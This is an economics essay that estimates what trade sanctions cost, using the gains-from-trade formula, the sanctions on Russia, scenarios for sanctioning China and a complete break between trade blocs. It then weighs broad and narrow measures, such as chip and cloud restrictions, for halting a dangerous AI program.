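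Ending trade reduces what people can buy by raising the average price they pay. In these models, if home goods have a price of 1 and foreign goods a price of *p*, buyers spend p^(−θ) dollars on foreign goods for every dollar they spend on home goods. The home share of spending is therefore λ = 1/(1 + p^(−θ)). The average price is (1 + p^(−θ))^(−1/θ), which equals λ^(1/θ). Without trade it would be 1, so the same income would buy only λ^(1/θ) times as much as it does with trade.

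Suppose a country spends 80 percent of its money on goods it makes itself. If θ is 4, a common long-run estimate, it would lose 1 − 0.8^0.25, or about 5 percent of its income. If θ is 0.4, it would lose 1 − 0.8^2.5, or about 43 percent.

The lower value of θ comes from North Korea, where Kim and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 between home and foreign goods. Subtracting 1 from the elasticity gives θ. When they added government subsidies to their model, the estimated elasticity rose to 1.5, which would reduce the loss in this example to 36 percent. When θ is this low, a small error in it changes the estimated loss a lot.

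Large countries usually lose less because they make more of what they use. About 92 percent of US spending goes to domestic goods. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, estimate that the United States would lose 1.7 percent of its income if θ were 5. The formula gives 4.1 percent if θ is 2 and 0.7 percent if it is 12. Belgium, which spends over 30 percent on imports, would lose 7.7 percent if θ were 5.

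### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all foreign goods alike, but a country can do without foreign wine more easily than foreign oil. It also ignores that a missing part can stop a whole factory. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report that the American loss rises from 1.8 to 4.4 percent in a model with separate industries, and to 8.3 percent when those industries also buy materials from one another. Neither model includes natural resources that are hard to replace, so countries without their own oil or gas could lose much more.

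The simple formula also describes a country that has finished adjusting. At first, buyers have few alternatives, so θ is low. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2024) reviews estimates of how θ rises over time. The table applies those values to the country that spends 80 percent on domestically produced goods.

| Time since trade ended | θ | Loss of income |
|---|---|---|
| First few months | 0.5 | 36% |
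| One year | 1.5 | 14% |
| Three years | 3 | 7% |
| Long run | 4 | 5% |

The early figures are rough because the formula was not designed for sudden changes, but they show why an abrupt embargo does much more harm than its long-run cost suggests.

In *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* (2024), Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues derive a version of the formula that lets the number of firms change over time. They estimate that Americans consume 28.3 percent more than they would without trade, compared with 10.5 percent in the original formula. Ending trade would therefore cut consumption by about 22 percent, or 9.5 percent under the original formula. Both losses are well above 1.7 percent, mainly because Boehm and colleagues think buyers switch less easily. They also find that the move away from trade is itself costly, because exporters' investments in foreign markets become worthless while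 the firms that will replace imports take years to grow.

### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

Russia was the world's eleventh-largest economy before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, *Retaliation and Resilience*, 2024). Western countries then banned exports that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value (Egorov, Makarin and Nigmatulina, *Trade Sanctions*, 2025).

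Western governments expected the sanctions to crash the Russian economy. The Atlantic Council, an American research organization, attributes the economy's survival in 2022 to high energy prices and weak enforcement, and adds that trade with China helped replace the European market. By late 2025 growth had slowed and oil and gas income had fallen, but *The Russian economy in 2025* (Atlantic Council, 2025) still describes the position as "precarious but manageable".

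Nobody has a firm figure for the damage to Russia from sanctions alone. Chatham House's *The ‘Fortress Russia’ economy has adapted well to pressure* (2025) estimates that Russian output was about 12 percent lower in 2025 than it might have been, but attributes the gap to a decade of President Vladimir Putin's economic policies. In the model that Baqaee and colleagues use, Russia's long-run loss from a complete break with Western countries is 4.9 percent. The real sanctions covered less trade but also restricted finance, so that figure is only a rough guide to their effect.

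Official trade data probably exaggerate some of Russia's losses. Goods from Europe now reach Russia through Turkey and former Soviet neighbors, according to Re: Russia, a website that publishes analysis of the country. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025) compared radar images of Russian ports with the position signals that ships broadcast. After the sanctions, activity at the western ports disappeared from the ship-tracking records but still showed up on radar.

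European countries paid mainly through energy. An earlier study also called *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, forecast in 2022 that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. Prices rose so much that Russia earned more from selling raw materials to the European Union in 2022 than before the sanctions, according to Re: Russia. For about a year, therefore, part of what European buyers lost went to Russia.

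The countries that imposed sanctions on Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014 did not share the burden equally. *Coalitions for Sanctions Heighten Costs for Russia* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400,000 simulations of those sanctions. Acting together increased Russia's losses and reduced those of the sanctioning countries, but some of them still lost much more than others. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia had the lowest costs, according to the German science news service idw. Hinz suggested that countries with low costs compensate those with high ones, much as allies share military spending.

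### Scenarios for sanctioning China

*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a 2023 report by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that G7 sanctions on China's central bank and four largest commercial banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and investment flows at risk.

This estimate measures payments that the sanctions could interrupt, not lost income, and Chinese companies would eventually move many of those payments to other banks. China does not publish how much trade each bank handles, so the researchers assumed that the four banks' share of cross-border payments equaled their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. They call the result a rough estimate that is probably too low.

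Their 2024 sequel, *Retaliation and Resilience*, adds China's likely response. In its severe scenario, about $358 billion of G7 goods exports to China would be at risk, and China could restrict $477 billion of its goods exports to the G7. At least $460 billion of G7 investment in China would also be at risk. These amounts can't be added into a total loss, because the first two are yearly trade and the third is the value of assets such as factories. Nearly 45 million jobs in China depend on G7 demand. Wright and colleagues think China would restrict goods that are hard to replace, such as rare earths and drug ingredients, rather than match every sanction.

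China did something similar in 2025, when it restricted rare-earth exports after American tariff threats. Car production lines in the United States and Europe nearly stopped before the two sides agreed to a truce, according to The Next Web's *Decoupling from China would cost the West $23.6tn* (2026).

The figure in that headline comes from the consultancy EY-Parthenon and measures the investment needed to reproduce China's industrial capacity elsewhere by 2050. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, reports that the American share is $13.7 trillion, or around $550 billion a year. That annual amount is nearly as much as the $600 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in data centers by 2026. Some of the money would buy useful factories, so it is not a pure loss.

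### A complete break in trade

Baqaee and colleagues come closer to measuring lost income. They model 43 countries with 56 industries each, divide the countries into a Western bloc, a bloc of China and its allies, and a neutral group, and then simulate an end to all trade between the first two. They measure the loss in national spending by households, governments and investors.

| Country | First few months | One year | Long run |
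|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.0% | 3–4% | 1.3–1.5% |
| China | Up to 7.8% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Russia | Up to 21.5% | Not given | 4.9% |

The United States would lose 0.5 to 0.6 percent in the long run, and Japan about 1.2 percent. China would lose more than most Western countries because the Western bloc is so large that it takes a bigger share of China's trade. Research described in Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy* finds a wider gap, with China losing 5 to 11 times as much as the United States in the short run. The country that loses less may still give in first if its voters or companies are less willing to accept the loss.

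These estimates probably understate the cost of a real crisis. The model leaves out the recession that could follow when companies stop investing and workers lose their jobs, and it assumes that neutral countries keep trading with both sides. *Calculating the Costs of Decoupling* (2023), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, argues that the scenarios are unrealistic and the conclusions therefore problematic.

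Breaking off trade gradually over about three years would cost much less than a sudden break, because companies could find new suppliers while most of the old trade continued. But governments that feared an AI program was months from success would have to break off trade suddenly, which is the most expensive way to do it.

Neutral countries would also suffer. The Atlantic Council expects that full sanctions on Chinese banks would shrink export markets for countries such as Angola and Brazil, weaken many currencies and raise the cost of borrowing dollars. Rhodium Group's *Avoiding Entanglement* examines how Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia might respond to pressure from both Washington and Beijing. New trade and financial barriers already reduce world output by $213 billion to $307 billion, according to a report covered in The Tribune's *Global economic fragmentation could slash USD 6.9 trillion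 from world GDP*.

### Costs for three kinds of target

A small state that hosts data centers would lose the most relative to its income. If it spent 70 percent of its money on domestic goods, the formula gives a loss of about 21 percent after a year and 9 percent in the long run. The countries imposing the sanctions would lose very little. One that spent 0.1 percent of its money on the target's goods would lose about 0.03 percent of its income in the long run. The main exception would be foreign companies that had paid for the data centers and could no longer use them.

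The effect of sanctions on a mid-sized economy would depend on who joined them. Russia's experience suggests that such a country can avoid collapse if one large partner keeps trading with it. If the country made chips or chipmaking equipment, cutting off its exports could also stop factories in the countries imposing the sanctions. Such losses could be large. The Atlantic Council cites a 2022 Rhodium Group estimate that a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year.

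Sanctions on China would cost it a few percent of its income, but China could retaliate against the AI industries of the countries imposing them, because it refines many of the materials in chips, batteries and magnets. Sanctions on the United States are harder to imagine. Even if every country stopped trading with it, most estimates that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review put its loss between 2 and 8 percent of its income, although the newer formula gives a higher estimate. Other countries would lose American chips, software and cloud services, on which many of their businesses depend.

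The most serious danger with either country is war. Wright and colleagues warn that economic and military conflict could become hard to tell apart in a crisis over Taiwan. The same could happen in a crisis over AI, especially if a government thought the sanctions were meant to weaken it before an attack.

Civilians in any of these countries could also lose services that run on the same computers as the AI program. A data center that trains a model may also process hospital records, bank payments or translations. Scher and colleagues would try to protect such uses by letting people keep running existing AI models in monitored facilities. They also want tamper-resistant controls built into chips, which would allow more civilian use with fewer inspections. A general ban on selling computers or electricity equipment would restrict civilian uses along with the AI program.

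### Whether preventing a catastrophe justifies the cost

Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They argue that governments already take strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry. They accept that their proposed agreement would give up some useful AI and impose costs on companies and financial markets, but they think racing to build superintelligence is worse.

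Pressure on a whole economy could save more lives than it takes if it works. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction from 10 to 9.9 percent would save 8 million lives on average. For comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues attribute about 564,000 deaths a year to all unilateral sanctions together.

But the 10 percent figure summarizes expert opinion, and the case for sanctions depends on how much they would reduce the risk. UN attempts at coercion have seldom succeeded, and a government under sanctions might hide the program or hurry to finish it. If that made an accident or a war more likely, the same large numbers would be a reason not to impose them.

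Broad sanctions would also have to do better than narrower measures, not just better than nothing. If refusing to sell chips would delay a program by two years and a full embargo would delay it by two years and a month, the embargo would add only one month of delay for its additional cost.

The other objection is about fairness. Most of the people who would lose income have a strong interest in stopping the program, since they would also die in a catastrophe, but they have no say in it. In an authoritarian state, they cannot vote out the government that runs the program. People in third countries have even less influence, and Hinz's idea of sharing costs would not help them because it covers only the countries imposing the sanctions.

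The moral case for a broad embargo is weakest when the program needs little money and its government ignores the public. It is stronger when the leaders could stop the program quickly and depend on the people who would lose income.

### Narrower measures

Sanctions do the most harm when they stop goods that a buyer mostly imports and cannot easily replace. Advanced chips fit that description for most AI programs, while most households depend far more directly on food, fuel and medicine. Governments can therefore hurt a program more than the population by restricting chips rather than those necessities.

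| Measure | Effect on the program | Who else pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling AI chips and parts | Limits new computing power | Chip companies and civilian users | Existing chips and smuggling |
| End cloud access | Removes rented computers quickly | Cloud companies and their other customers | Does not affect the program's own computers |
| Cut off finance for AI firms | Makes expansion more expensive | Investors and workers at those firms | The state can provide the money |
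| End most trade | Reduces national income | The population, senders and third countries | The government can protect the program |

Cloud restrictions can target individual users in a way that chip controls can't, because a provider can close one customer's account and leave a hospital's running. The provider can also restore access the same day if the sanctioned government agrees to inspections. But providers would need to know what their customers are doing, and an AI program could rent computers through front companies.

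Financial measures work best against private firms that need outside investors to build large data centers. They would do little against a program that needs only a few hundred chips or has a state budget. Sanctions on a single bank are also easy to avoid. After the United States cut the Bank of Dandong off from its financial system in 2017, the bank could still deal with other Chinese banks. The Atlantic Council expects the same problem if the G7 sanctions small banks that finance China's military.

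Narrow measures can also provoke much larger retaliation. The same study estimates that restrictions on China's aerospace industry would directly affect at least $2.2 billion of G7 exports, but that Chinese retaliation could affect another $33 billion. Together, these equal only about 1 percent of the $3 trillion in payments that full bank sanctions would put at risk.
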